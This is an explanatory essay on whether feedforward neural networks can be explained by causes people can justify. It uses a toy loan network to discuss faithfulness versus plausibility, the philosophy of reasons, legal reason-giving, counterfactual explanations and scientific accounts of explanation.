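# Can feedforward networks be explained by causes people can justify, and what would a single objective for explanations require?

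## What is a feedforward network, and what counts as a decision inside it?

A feedforward neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers into a prediction by passing it through a series of layers, with no loops. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Or the input might be the entries on a loan form, and the output a decision to lend. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, and a training procedure then adjusts their numerical settings until the outputs match a large set of examples. Nobody writes the steps between input and output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. The field of interpretability tries to find out what they have learned.

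### From one layer to a whole network

A layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list. To get each new number, it multiplies every input by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant (the *bias*), and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A negative sum becomes zero and a positive sum goes through unchanged. Each number that a layer computes on the way from input to output is a *hidden unit*; much of the literature says *neuron*. With a layer's weights in a table W and its biases in a list c, the layer is ReLU(Wx + c), and the network is one layer inside another:

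f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)) …))

The nonlinear step is needed because a linear function of a linear function is also linear, so without it a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer (*Feedforward Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter on artint.info). The last layer usually has a function suited to the task. For a yes-or-no question, it is often the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose values lie between 0 and 1 and can serve as probabilities.

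For a given input, each ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its weighted sum unchanged to the next layer. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) defines the activation pattern of an input as the list of these on/off states across the network. All the inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. Within a region, every off unit contributes zero and every on unit contributes a weighted sum. Because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum, the network reduces to a single linear formula, f(x) = Ax + c, with the same A and c for every input in the region. At a border, some unit switches and a different formula applies. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, trained a small network with two hidden layers of 24 units to reproduce a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater, and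 the surface it learned was a patchwork of flat facets.

Anyone who has a ReLU network's weights can write down the exact formula that applies to a given input. But they can't tell from the formula why the borders between regions lie where they do, or what a region has to do with the categories people use.

Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, are feedforward networks. In them, each unit takes its input from a small patch, and units at different positions use the same weights, which *The Local Learning Principle* calls exact weight sharing. Barez and colleagues describe the feedforward block in a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The block has one hidden layer and works separately on each position in the text, while another mechanism, attention, moves information between positions.

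### The loan network

An example small enough to check by hand will be useful throughout. It is an invention, and no bank uses it. The *loan network* has two inputs: a is 1 if the applicant has a verified income and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the applicant's postcode is on a favoured list and 0 otherwise. It has one hidden unit,

h = ReLU(2a + b − 2),

and the output is approval when h is above 0.

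| Income (a) | Postcode (b) | 2a + b − 2 | h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | refusal |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | refusal |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refusal |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approval |

Only the applicant with both a verified income and a favoured postcode gets the loan. If we let a and b take any value, the line 2a + b = 2 divides the plane into two regions, with h equal to 0 in one and 2a + b − 2 in the other. The applicant with a verified income but without a favoured postcode is on the line.

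An *internal decision* is the state of a hidden unit, or of a group of units, that makes a difference to the output. The term does not imply deliberation. We can test whether a unit's state qualifies by setting the unit to a chosen value, changing nothing else, and checking whether the output changes. Forcing h to 0 for the applicant (1, 1) turns the approval into a refusal, and forcing it to 1 for (0, 0) turns the refusal into an approval, so whether h is on or off is an internal decision. If the network had a second hidden unit that copied the income input a but had an outgoing weight of 0, that unit would match income perfectly, but its state would not be an internal decision because it could not affect the output.

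*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) likens a ReLU unit, which lets a signal through or suppresses it, to a branch in a decision tree. A decision tree is a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests. The likeness is limited because people build trees from features they already understand, such as income above some threshold, while a network learns its features and their interactions during training.

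### Why trained networks are harder to read

The unit h is readable because someone chose its weights for a purpose. Training instead runs examples through the network, measures the error in the final output, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The examples specify what the output should be, but not what any hidden unit should stand for.

artint.info shows the difference on a rule with three yes-or-no inputs, "if x then y else z". The hand-built solution has two hidden units. ReLU(x + y − 1) is on exactly when x and y are both true, ReLU(−x + z) is on exactly when x is false and z is true, and either one pushes the output to yes. A network of the same shape, after 10,000 training passes through the data, came within 1% of the right answer in the worst case, with these weights:

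h₁ = ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)

h₂ = ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)

output = sigmoid(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95)

The chapter comments that even this network is difficult to explain, and that weights as tidy as the hand-built ones do not arise in practice. A reader can still work it out by trying all eight possible inputs. The constant 4.95 makes yes the default. The unit h₁ is on in six of the eight cases and pushes towards no, while h₂ is large only when x and y are both true, and then it outweighs h₁. This is the hand-built rule with one of its two conditions inverted, since h₁ is off, or nearly off, exactly when the corresponding hand-built unit is on. Trying every input is not practical for much larger networks. The chapter's next network, which recognises handwritten digits, has 784 inputs, 512 hidden units and about 407,000 weights and biases.

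A second training run might also have ended with different weights but the same outputs. If the loan network's hidden unit were replaced with ReLU(a + b − 1), h would have the same value as before for all four applicants, so no record of who got a loan could distinguish the two networks. Yet the old unit gave income twice the weight of postcode, while the new one weights them equally.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in two-layer networks without the nonlinear step, where exact algebra is possible. Multiplying the first layer by any invertible table of numbers and the second by its inverse can change the hidden values, but it leaves every output the same. Among the many solutions to one task, they could pick a network whose hidden values for a set of items trace the shape of an elephant, and it still answered correctly.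 But if the outputs must also withstand small random changes to the weights, the hidden values have to reflect the structure of the task. Simulations of nonlinear networks gave results consistent with this.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a visual example of the same point. A small network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, and its outputs together form an image of a skull. The image is excellent, but the usual training method tends to leave separate yet entangled pathways for the two sides of the face, where a person would expect the network to represent the symmetry once and use it for both.

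It can therefore be impossible to infer a network's mechanism from its outputs. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare a feedforward chain with a network that has loops. The two are built to give identical responses to every input at the moment the response is due, so no number of trials that set the input and read that response can distinguish them. Recording from one interior unit can distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

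We would learn more from looking inside a network if each unit represented one thing. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called that arrangement local. They contrasted it with a *distributed* one, in which a pattern over many units represents each entity and each unit helps represent many entities. They also warned that when a network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences, the feeling of understanding it can be an illusion, even for someone who wired it by hand.

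Many units in trained networks are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated features. One proposed reason is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example with three colours on two units. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), three arrows at equal angles. (These are the values before any ReLU, so they can be negative.) The first unit has the same value for green and blue, but a later layer can still recover a single colour exactly. To test for red, it applies ReLU to the first unit's value. Red gives 1, while green and blue give −1/2, which becomes 0. But when green and blue are both present, they add up to (−1, 0), and the same kind of test recovers each at only half strength. All three colours together add up to (0, 0),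 the same as no colour, so the scheme works well only when few features are present at once.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) treats superposition as one type of distributed representation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features with no overlap also produce polysemantic units if the features do not line up with the units. For example, if one feature is stored as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), neither interferes with the other, but each unit responds to both. Barez and colleagues judge that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. It is well established that single units carry several meanings, but the cause is still open.

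### What an explanation has to be faithful to

An *explanation* of a prediction is an account of why the network gave that output. Many explanations are *post-hoc*, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after training, for instance by scoring each input's contribution. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, treat these explanations as models of the model. A *built-in* explanation is part of the computation. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, the network predicts concepts that people chose in advance, and its output then depends on those predictions.

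An *intervention* means setting an input or a hidden unit to a chosen value and observing what changes, as when we set h to 0 above. Interventions can also test explanations. Oh and Jin recount how DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays and found that the explanations highlighted, among other things, the marker that distinguishes left from right. When the researchers swapped the marker between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size, so the marker was driving the predictions.

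An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it describes the network accurately, and *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg, along with their view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Faithfulness can be *behavioural*, meaning accuracy about what the network does, or *internal*, meaning accuracy about how it does it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a test of behavioural faithfulness, which is whether the explanation helps an observer predict the network's outputs on related inputs.

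Suppose the applicant (1, 1) asks why the loan was approved. "Because your income was verified" is plausible, but an observer who relied on it would wrongly expect approval for (1, 0). "Because you had both a verified income and a favoured postcode, and the network requires both" lets the observer predict all four decisions correctly. It is behaviourally faithful but doesn't describe the inside of the network. "Because a hidden unit counts income twice and postcode once, and the total exceeded 2" is internally faithful to the loan network. It is false of the network with ReLU(a + b − 1), even though both networks make the same decision for each applicant.

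Even behavioural faithfulness has no single agreed measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, comprehensiveness, deletes the features that the explanation names and rewards a large fall in the network's score. Another, sufficiency, keeps only those features and rewards a small fall. For example, consider the explanation "income" for the applicant (1, 1), with h as the score and 0 standing for a deleted input. Without income, h drops from 1 to 0, which is the best possible result for comprehensiveness. With income alone, h also drops from 1 to 0, which is the worst possible result for sufficiency. Neither measure is wrong, because income was necessary for the approval but not enough for it, and the word "income"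 alone doesn't specify which of these the explanation claims. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure must be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

Lending is such a setting. In the United States, as they note, a creditor who refuses a loan must state the principal reasons, and these must reflect the actual basis of the decision. For the applicant (1, 0), an honest notice of the loan network's decision would name the postcode. The applicant could accept that the notice is accurate and still object that a postcode is not a good reason to refuse a loan. Interventions on the network can show what caused the prediction, but whether that cause is a good reason for it depends on the standards of lending. A *human-justifiable cause* is one that did cause the prediction and that a person could defend as a good reason for it.

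## When does the cause of a prediction also justify it?

In the loan network, a favoured postcode causes approval but is a poor reason for it. Likewise, what makes a person act may not be a good reason for the act. Philosophers have terms for this distinction, and most of these terms also apply to networks.

### Causes, motives and good reasons

Much of the modern discussion starts from Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). Davidson asks how a reason is connected to the action it explains. He answers that the agent has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, believes that this action is of that kind, and acts because of the two together. For example, someone flips a switch because they want to turn on the light and believe that the switch will do it. Many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons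 could not be causes, and according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for ending that consensus.

The argument depends on the word "because", since a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant has a verified income but approves the loan because the applicant is a cousin. The income is a reason to approve the loan, but it isn't why the officer approves it. Similarly, the hidden unit that copies the income input and has an outgoing weight of 0 holds information that would support an approval, but the unit has no effect on the prediction.

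Davidson grants that any reason someone acts on justifies the action in a thin sense, since from the agent's point of view there was "something to be said for the action". This holds even for the officer with the cousin. Whether the reason was a good one is a separate question, and most philosophers now distinguish two kinds of reason. A *motivating reason* is the consideration the agent acted on, and a *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, but the government's motivating reason may have been that ministers stood to profit from their shares in a rival firm whose drinks contain little sugar.

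The encyclopedia entry also separates the motivating reason from what explains the action. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona is her infidelity, as he sees it. She is faithful, so what explains the killing is the fact that he believes otherwise. Networks are open to a similar error because they receive records, not the facts themselves. If a clerk enters 1 for an income that nobody verified, the entry can cause an approval although no verified income exists to support it. Philosophers disagree about similar human cases, such as whether someone who orders a gin and tonic and gets petrol that looks like one has a normative reason to drink it. "Objectivists" hold that there is no such reason, while "perspectivists" hold that a reasonable false belief can supply one. In lending, we can excuse the officer who trusted the entry and still want the decision reviewed.

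One normative reason can also outweigh another. A postcode might help predict who repays a loan. But in highly segregated areas it can stand in for race, as Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, and that is a weighty reason against using it. A postcode can therefore be good evidence about repayment and still be a poor reason for approval, because lending has to meet other standards besides accuracy.

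### Faithful or unfaithful, good reason or bad

An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, and the actual cause can be a good or a poor reason, which gives four combinations. The cancer classifiers in this table are hypothetical, like the loan network. A heat map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most.

| Explanation | Actual cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Good reason | The loan network refuses (0, 1), and the notice names the missing proof of income. |
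| Faithful | Poor reason | The loan network refuses (1, 0), and the notice names the postcode. |
| Unfaithful | Good reason | A cancer classifier responds to the ragged edge of a lump, but the heat map marks an empty corner of the scan. |
| Unfaithful | Poor reason | A cancer classifier responds to a line that the scanner left on the image, but the heat map marks the lump. |

The last case is the most dangerous. Suppose one hospital treats most of the cancer patients in the training data, and its scanner leaves a faint line at the edge of each image. A network can then score well by detecting the line. A doctor looks at the heat map, sees suspicious tissue marked, and is satisfied. The doctor is right that such tissue would justify the diagnosis, but it didn't produce the output, and the network may miss the same disease at a hospital with a different scanner. In the chest X-ray study that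 Oh and Jin recount, the explanations did highlight an irrelevant marker, so the researchers could catch the fault.

If the classifier had really used the tissue, the doctor would have seen the same heat map, so no amount of medical knowledge can show from the picture alone whether it used the tissue or the line. Testing this requires erasing the line, and then separately the lump, to see whether the diagnosis changes. A network that relies on a bad cause needs retraining or different data. If only the explanation is wrong, as with the heat map that marks an empty corner, the network can stay as it is, but a doctor may reject sound predictions until someone replaces the explanation.

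### What explainable AI set out to provide

Ras, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, start from a person who has to answer for a decision, such as a doctor whose system predicts whether a patient has a terminal illness. In their view, such a person can hardly trust the recommendation or justify its use without a satisfactory explanation of the process behind it. They then list four features of a rationale that earns trust:

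- it is easy to interpret;
- the user can relate to it;
- it connects the decision with its context or with the user's earlier experience;
- it reflects the user's own intermediate thinking in reaching a decision.

All four describe how well the rationale fits the user, so they are features of plausibility. None requires the rationale to be true of the network, although the remark about the process suggests that Ras and colleagues want that too. The heat map over the lump could have all four. The last feature is the most awkward because a network may reach its output by steps quite unlike a doctor's. In that case, no account can both be faithful to those steps and match the doctor's thinking.

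What people want from an explanation is partly an empirical question. Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, so their explanations are *contrastive*. They expect one or two causes selected from many, and cognitive biases influence the selection. Explanations are also social, and people fit them to what they think the listener already believes. Causes satisfy people better than probabilities do. For example, "people in your area usually repay" is a weak answer without an explanation of why they repay.

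These habits give the person explaining a prediction considerable freedom over which cause to cite. Suppose the applicant (1, 1) asks why the network approved them but refused a neighbour on the same street who had no verified income. The answer is their verified income. If they ask why it approved them but refused a colleague in another district whose salary was equally well documented, the answer is their postcode. Both answers are true, so a bank can choose which cause the applicant hears about by choosing the comparison.

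A further difficulty is that people read intentions into explanations, even faithful ones. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers in which a selector picks out some of the words and a predictor sees only those words. Researchers have generally accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because nothing else reached the predictor. But training doesn't guarantee that the system works as a reader will naturally suppose, by picking out the important words and then judging the text by what they say. The selector could decide the answer itself and signal it by position, for instance by picking words near the beginning for "positive" and near the end for "negative".

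To see whether such a signal was available, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict the system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. Its accuracy reached 69.1% on film reviews with two classes, against 50% by chance, and 42.4% on news stories with four topics, against 25%. On one other dataset, it barely beat chance for one of the systems (33.45% against 33.33%). The results show that the positions carry information about the decision but, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, don't prove that the predictor uses it.

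One of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples closely resembles the cancer scan. A film review mentions the history of Iran and adds that the viewer was disappointed by the film's length. A selector might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then pass only the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which reaches the same verdict. The predictor did use "disappointed", and the word is a good reason for the verdict, but the selector had already reached that verdict for a bad reason. Jacovi and Goldberg call the reader's contribution *social attribution*, meaning that people ascribe beliefs and goals to the system based on what it does. They ask for explanations whose causal account matches the intentions that readers will ascribe to the system.

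### Does an explanation require opening the network?

The case for looking inside a network is roughly that finding a good reason for an output is not enough, because the network may have reached the output in some other way. We also have to know what produced it. Records of inputs and outputs can fit more than one mechanism, as they did with the two versions of the loan network, so someone has to examine the mechanism.

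Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, doubt that examining a network's internal computation helps to explain its decisions. They imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network, which has 10 layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. She points to a unit in the middle whose first output is 13,483 and asks what that number shows about her, and the bank cannot answer. Cappelen and Dever think she is looking in the wrong place, because what a system's state is about depends on external matters such as the system's history. People have always explained and justified their decisions without knowing anything about the neural networks in their own heads. Cappelen and Dever infer that explanation doesn't require knowledge of the internal computation, and they find it "exceedingly tempting"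 to conclude that such knowledge is also irrelevant.

The loan network supports part of this. We can find out that the postcode matters by changing it and watching the output, without seeing the weights. We also can't learn from the arithmetic that *a* stands for verified income, because the formula 2a + b − 2 would be the same if *a* recorded whether the applicant owned a dog.

But evidence from inside the network can be relevant even if it is unnecessary. Fingerprints are still evidence in a burglary that detectives could solve without them. The digit-recognising network in the previous section has 784 inputs, so tests can cover only a tiny share of the images it might receive, and examining its internals could reveal a dependence that the tests missed. An explanation of the output needs to cover both what a hidden unit represents and whether the network uses it. Facts outside the network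 may well determine what the unit represents, but whether the network uses it depends on what happens inside.

The comparison with people is also less favourable to networks than it seems. People who give a reason usually speak for themselves, and others can question them and hold them to it the next time. When a post-hoc explanation gives a reason for one prediction, nothing ensures that the network will use the same reason in the next case. As Davidson's argument implies, people can also cite a reason that they had but did not act on, so the reasons they give are not always the true causes of their actions.

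A different objection comes from *reliabilism*, the view that relying on a source is justified if the source is usually right, however it works. Huang and Grote describe how this view applies to machine learning. Developers measure a network's errors on data not used in training. If there is enough of this data and future cases come from the same distribution, this gives a good estimate of future errors, however obscure the network is. Experts check the network and the public relies on them, much as it does with science.

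The argument depends heavily on the assumption about future cases. Suppose a bank tests two networks on 1,000 past applicants, 980 of whom have both a verified income and a favoured postcode, or neither. One network approves on income alone, the other on postcode alone. They disagree about only 20 people, so their accuracy can differ by at most two percentage points. If the bank then expands into a region where the two features no longer go together, one of the networks may become far less accurate. An explanation could have revealed this risk beforehand. Reliabilists can answer that there are easier ways to detect it, and Huang and Grote report that some researchers regard explanations as a sanity check at best and prefer cleaner data and automatic detection of unfamiliar inputs.

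Reliabilists have a harder time with individual cases. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's network places at high risk of chronic fatigue because of his diet. The link is sensible, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to cause too much iron. If the network is right 95% of the time, he can't tell from that record alone whether his prediction is among the 5% that are wrong. Once he knows that it depended on his diet, he can argue that it is.

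A record of accuracy also can't show that a cause was acceptable. Cappelen and Dever agree with Lucie that the bank can't simply tell her a reliable but incomprehensible algorithm made the decision, because she is entitled to a justifying reason. They admit that they haven't shown how to get one from the network. A good record can justify the bank in using a network, and for many purposes, such as sorting photographs, nobody needs more. But a person whom the bank refuses is asking for a reason that justifies the refusal.

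### Giving reasons in law

Legal systems have long required reasons from people who decide about others. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, separate an explanation, which picks out the main factors behind a decision, from a justification, which also shows why the decision is right and just. They find four purposes in the legal practice:

- Having to state reasons makes the person deciding more careful, which leads to better and fairer decisions.
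- Reasons support due process by giving the people affected something to challenge.
- They respect both sides as people who can act on reasons.
- They strengthen the authority of whoever decides, because people accept a decision more readily when it comes with reasons.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that machine-generated explanations for the public fail at, or are unsuited to, all of these purposes except the last. Giving reasons works by pressuring a person to slow down and worry about their reputation and what a reviewer will think, and a network does none of this. Machine-generated explanations can still make decisions more acceptable, but this can do harm if the explanation is wrong or designed to manipulate.

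This argument is strong for the network but weaker for the bank. A bank that has to give "your postcode" as the reason for a refusal has an incentive to remove postcodes from the network's inputs. This puts pressure on the people who choose the inputs, but only if the notice has to give the actual cause of the refusal and not just a reason that sounds reasonable.

Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a due-process right to contest certain automated decisions, and Huang and Grote ask how far *counterfactual explanations* help them do so. Such an explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example "you would have got the loan with $5,000 more income". It is easy to produce and doesn't require access to the network's internals. Huang and Grote count a decision as contestable if the person has information they can use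 as grounds for demanding that it be revoked. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it need not be enough to get the decision revoked. They distinguish contestability from justifying the use of the model as a whole, and from *recourse*, which is advice on how to get a better decision in future.

A counterfactual that serves one purpose may be useless for another. In the loan network, applicant (0, 1) learns that a verified income would have brought approval. This is good advice for next time, but it gives no ground for complaint unless the bank's record is wrong. Applicant (1, 0) learns that a favoured postcode would have brought approval. Hardly anyone will move house for a loan, but this counterfactual gives the applicant grounds to challenge the decision.

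The applicant (0, 0) would still have been refused with only a verified income or only a favoured postcode. Only the two together would have changed the decision. If the bank's notice mentions only income, this applicant may get the documents, apply again and be refused again. Huang and Grote describe a similar problem in hiring, where "if you were white" and "if you were a man" might each make no difference to a rejected candidate while "if you were a white man" would. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of features as well as single ones. For two yes-or-no features there are three possible changes to test, and for ten there are 1,023.

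Because many counterfactuals can be true at once, an institution can disclose only those that do it no harm. Even the relevant counterfactual only identifies a cause, while a complaint must also show why the decision was wrong. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose lawsuit concerned job applications that failed because of a personality test. The relevant counterfactual is that Behm would have got an interview with a better score. But Behm also had to show that the low score came from bipolar disorder and that the disorder was irrelevant to the work. If a person's file contains an error, a counterfactual may not reveal it, and letting people check their own records is simpler.

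Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual explanation is usually not enough. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the statistics. They limit the number because unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. Paying case workers removes much of the cost advantage that made counterfactuals attractive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

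### Can a network have reasons of its own?

The normative reasons so far have come from outside the network, from medicine or the standards of lending, but could the network itself act for a reason, as the loan officer did? Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, consider agents that learn by reinforcement, a method that adjusts an agent's behaviour to maximise a numerical reward. They observe that agents trained on human feedback can offer no real justification for a choice beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". They also explain why making the right choice is not enough, using the example of two agents who give the same amount to Doctors Without Borders. One gives because people are dying and the other because most doctors have brown eyes, and only the first, in a phrase they borrow, gets things right.

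On Davidson's account, the loan network would have a reason only if it had something like a belief and something like a favourable attitude. The belief is easier to supply, because the input *a* varies with whether the applicant has a verified income, and Cappelen and Dever argue that states of an AI system can have content if they stand in the right external relations. They also hold that there are no reasons without content, so having content would be a first step towards having reasons.

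The attitude is much harder to find. The network responds to income but not to whether income counts in favour of a loan, so its weight of 2 on income differs from a preference for lending to people who can repay. Suppose the bank discovers that most of the income documents from one town are forgeries. A loan officer who cares about repayment would stop relying on them, while the network would go on multiplying the reported incomes by 2. A reinforcement learner's reward is a little closer to an attitude, although its designers usually decide what the reward is for.

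Glock contrasts Davidson's view that reasons are mental states with the view that reasons are what people believe or desire, that is, facts or states of affairs outside the mind. On the second view, an applicant's verified income is a reason to lend even if the network has nothing like a belief. But it doesn't follow that the network acted for that reason.

Systems built around a language model are a less clear case, because they can state reasons in words and change an answer when someone disputes it. Whether the stated reason produced the answer is again a causal question, which interventions can test. The loan network clearly contributes only causes. The people who put the postcode on the form and chose to act on the output had motivating reasons, and it is up to them to defend the causes of the network's predictions.

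## Is a large network too complex to be explained?

One sentence is enough to explain every decision of the loan network, which has a single hidden unit. Networks that read medical scans can have millions of weights, and many researchers believe that the complexity that makes them accurate also makes them impossible to explain. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, set out where this belief leads when it is combined with a common view about trust:

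1. On hard tasks, only complex networks are highly accurate.
2. The more complex a network is, the less explainable it is.
3. If we can't explain a network, we can't assess whether it is trustworthy.

It follows that we are least able to assess the trustworthiness of the most accurate networks. Erasmus and colleagues find this odd, because accuracy should count in a network's favour. They deny that complexity makes a network less explainable. According to their *indefeasibility thesis*, adding complexity to an explanation never makes the thing being explained less explainable. They accept that the added complexity can make the explanation worse or harder to follow, but hold that it is still an explanation.

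### Four accounts of explanation

Erasmus and colleagues defend the thesis with four well-known accounts of scientific explanation. Their example is a network that uses mammograms to grade breast density, a risk factor for cancer, on a four-level scale from fatty to dense. It is a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional design with 18 layers. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,977 others. It agreed with experts 77% of the time in that test and 90% of the time in later use at a hospital.

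| Account | What an explanation does | Everyday example | For the breast-density network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Deduces the event from particular facts and at least one law | A steel ball moved because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone brought a magnet close | Deduces the grade from the pixel values, all the weights, and the rule that the most probable grade wins |
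| Inductive-statistical | Shows that the event was probable, given a statistical law | A patient has breast cancer and carries a mutation that makes it more likely | Infers the high rate of agreement with experts from the training procedure and the images |
| Causal-mechanical | Traces the processes and interactions that led to the event | Two sound waves of opposite phase meet and cancel out | Follows the signals from unit to unit through the layers |
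| New mechanist | Identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce the event, without gaps | Ribosomes and other molecules assemble a protein | Lists the units and layers, what each one computes, and how the process starts and ends |

The argument for the thesis is much the same in each case. Suppose we replace the law about magnets with several more detailed laws that together imply it, and add the ball's starting distance and the friction of the table. The explanation gets longer, but the conclusion still follows deductively from laws and facts, which is all the deductive-nomological account requires. New evidence can change the probability in a statistical explanation without changing the kind of inference, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. In the same way, the derivation of a grade through 18 layers is enormously long but still a derivation.

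This standard for what counts as an explanation is easy to meet. Erasmus and colleagues admit that a deduction showing why salt dissolves would still be an explanation, though a much worse one, if someone added the irrelevant premise that the salt was under a spell.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), argues that the accounts don't fit networks at all. He considers the claim that networks are explainable trivial if it means only that something produced the prediction, and false if it means that people can always give a true description of what did. One of his reasons is that nobody can verify which weights the network used, since many different settings would fit the training data equally well. This is an obstacle for outsiders, who couldn't use a record of the loan network's decisions to tell its two versions apart. But developers don't have to infer the weights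 from the outputs, because they have them in a file and can use them to compute every hidden value.

Páez also points out that Hempel, who developed the first two accounts in the table, required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights is a long conjunction of particular facts. This is correct, but we can repair the explanation by treating the weights as particular facts, as physicists treat the masses of the planets. The general premise is then the formula for a layer, ReLU(Wx + c), which applies to every network of that design. Engineers chose this formula, so calling it a law may be a stretch, but the grade still follows from a general statement and particular facts.

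Páez objects that a network passes on numbers, not physical quantities, so any talk of causal processes is an analogy. This is a problem for the causal-mechanical and new mechanist accounts, which philosophers designed for physical things. It is less of a problem for causal claims we can test by intervention, such as those about the loan network's hidden unit. Páez agrees that a theory of causes based on "what if" questions would suit networks better.

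His objection to the statistical account is harder to answer. The training procedure and the images may explain why the network is usually right, but they don't explain to a patient why her scan was graded "dense". For a single prediction, the deductive account is therefore the most defensible, and it consists of a complete trace of the arithmetic.

### Does an explanation have to unify?

All four accounts assess an explanation on its own. The philosopher Kitcher, in the 1989 essay "Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World", argues that this is a mistake. One of his examples is a city whose hospitals record about 1.04 boys born for every girl over a century. Each birth has a complete causal history, but nobody who asks about the ratio wants thousands of such histories. The explanation is that natural selection favours roughly equal numbers of males and females at the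 age of reproduction, and more males die before reaching it. This also explains the ratio in other large human populations.

A complete trace of a network's arithmetic shows how it produced one output, but may not explain a pattern across many outputs. If the breast-density network gave higher grades to scans from one machine than to similar scans from another, we could print the trace for every scan and still not know why.

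In Kitcher's *unificationism*, to explain something is to derive it from a pattern of argument that also works for many other things. An *argument pattern* is a template for derivations, with blanks and instructions for filling them. For example, a pattern in genetics might include the claim that organisms with two copies of gene variant A develop trait P, where A and P are blanks. A set of patterns unifies our beliefs better if it yields conclusions about more phenomena, contains fewer patterns, and has more *stringent* patterns, meaning ones that put stricter limits on what can fill the blanks. Newton's mechanics does well in all these respects. A few laws, with blanks for masses, positions, velocities and forces, yield the orbits of the planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides.

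Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, agrees that the four accounts support the indefeasibility thesis but argues that unificationism contradicts it. The pattern for deriving a mammogram's grade from the weights is stringent enough, because only pixel values can fill the input blanks. But every weight is a premise, and a ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights. The conclusions are also narrow, since they all concern breast density. Joining the weights into one giant sentence would reduce the number of premises only nominally. Prasetya concludes that the network is not explainable in the unificationist sense, unless someone finds a smaller set of principles from which the weights follow.

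In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) concede that adding a description of a network can make a body of explanations less unified, but they reply that an unimpressive explanation is still an explanation. A derivation outside the most unifying set may belong to a less unifying one, and they think a unificationist should accept it on that basis. They add that unification is a property of theories, not single derivations, so we should look for it in theories about networks. Researchers use gradient descent, the standard training method, to analyse many different systems, and the ResNet-18 design can sort images into more than 1,000 categories.

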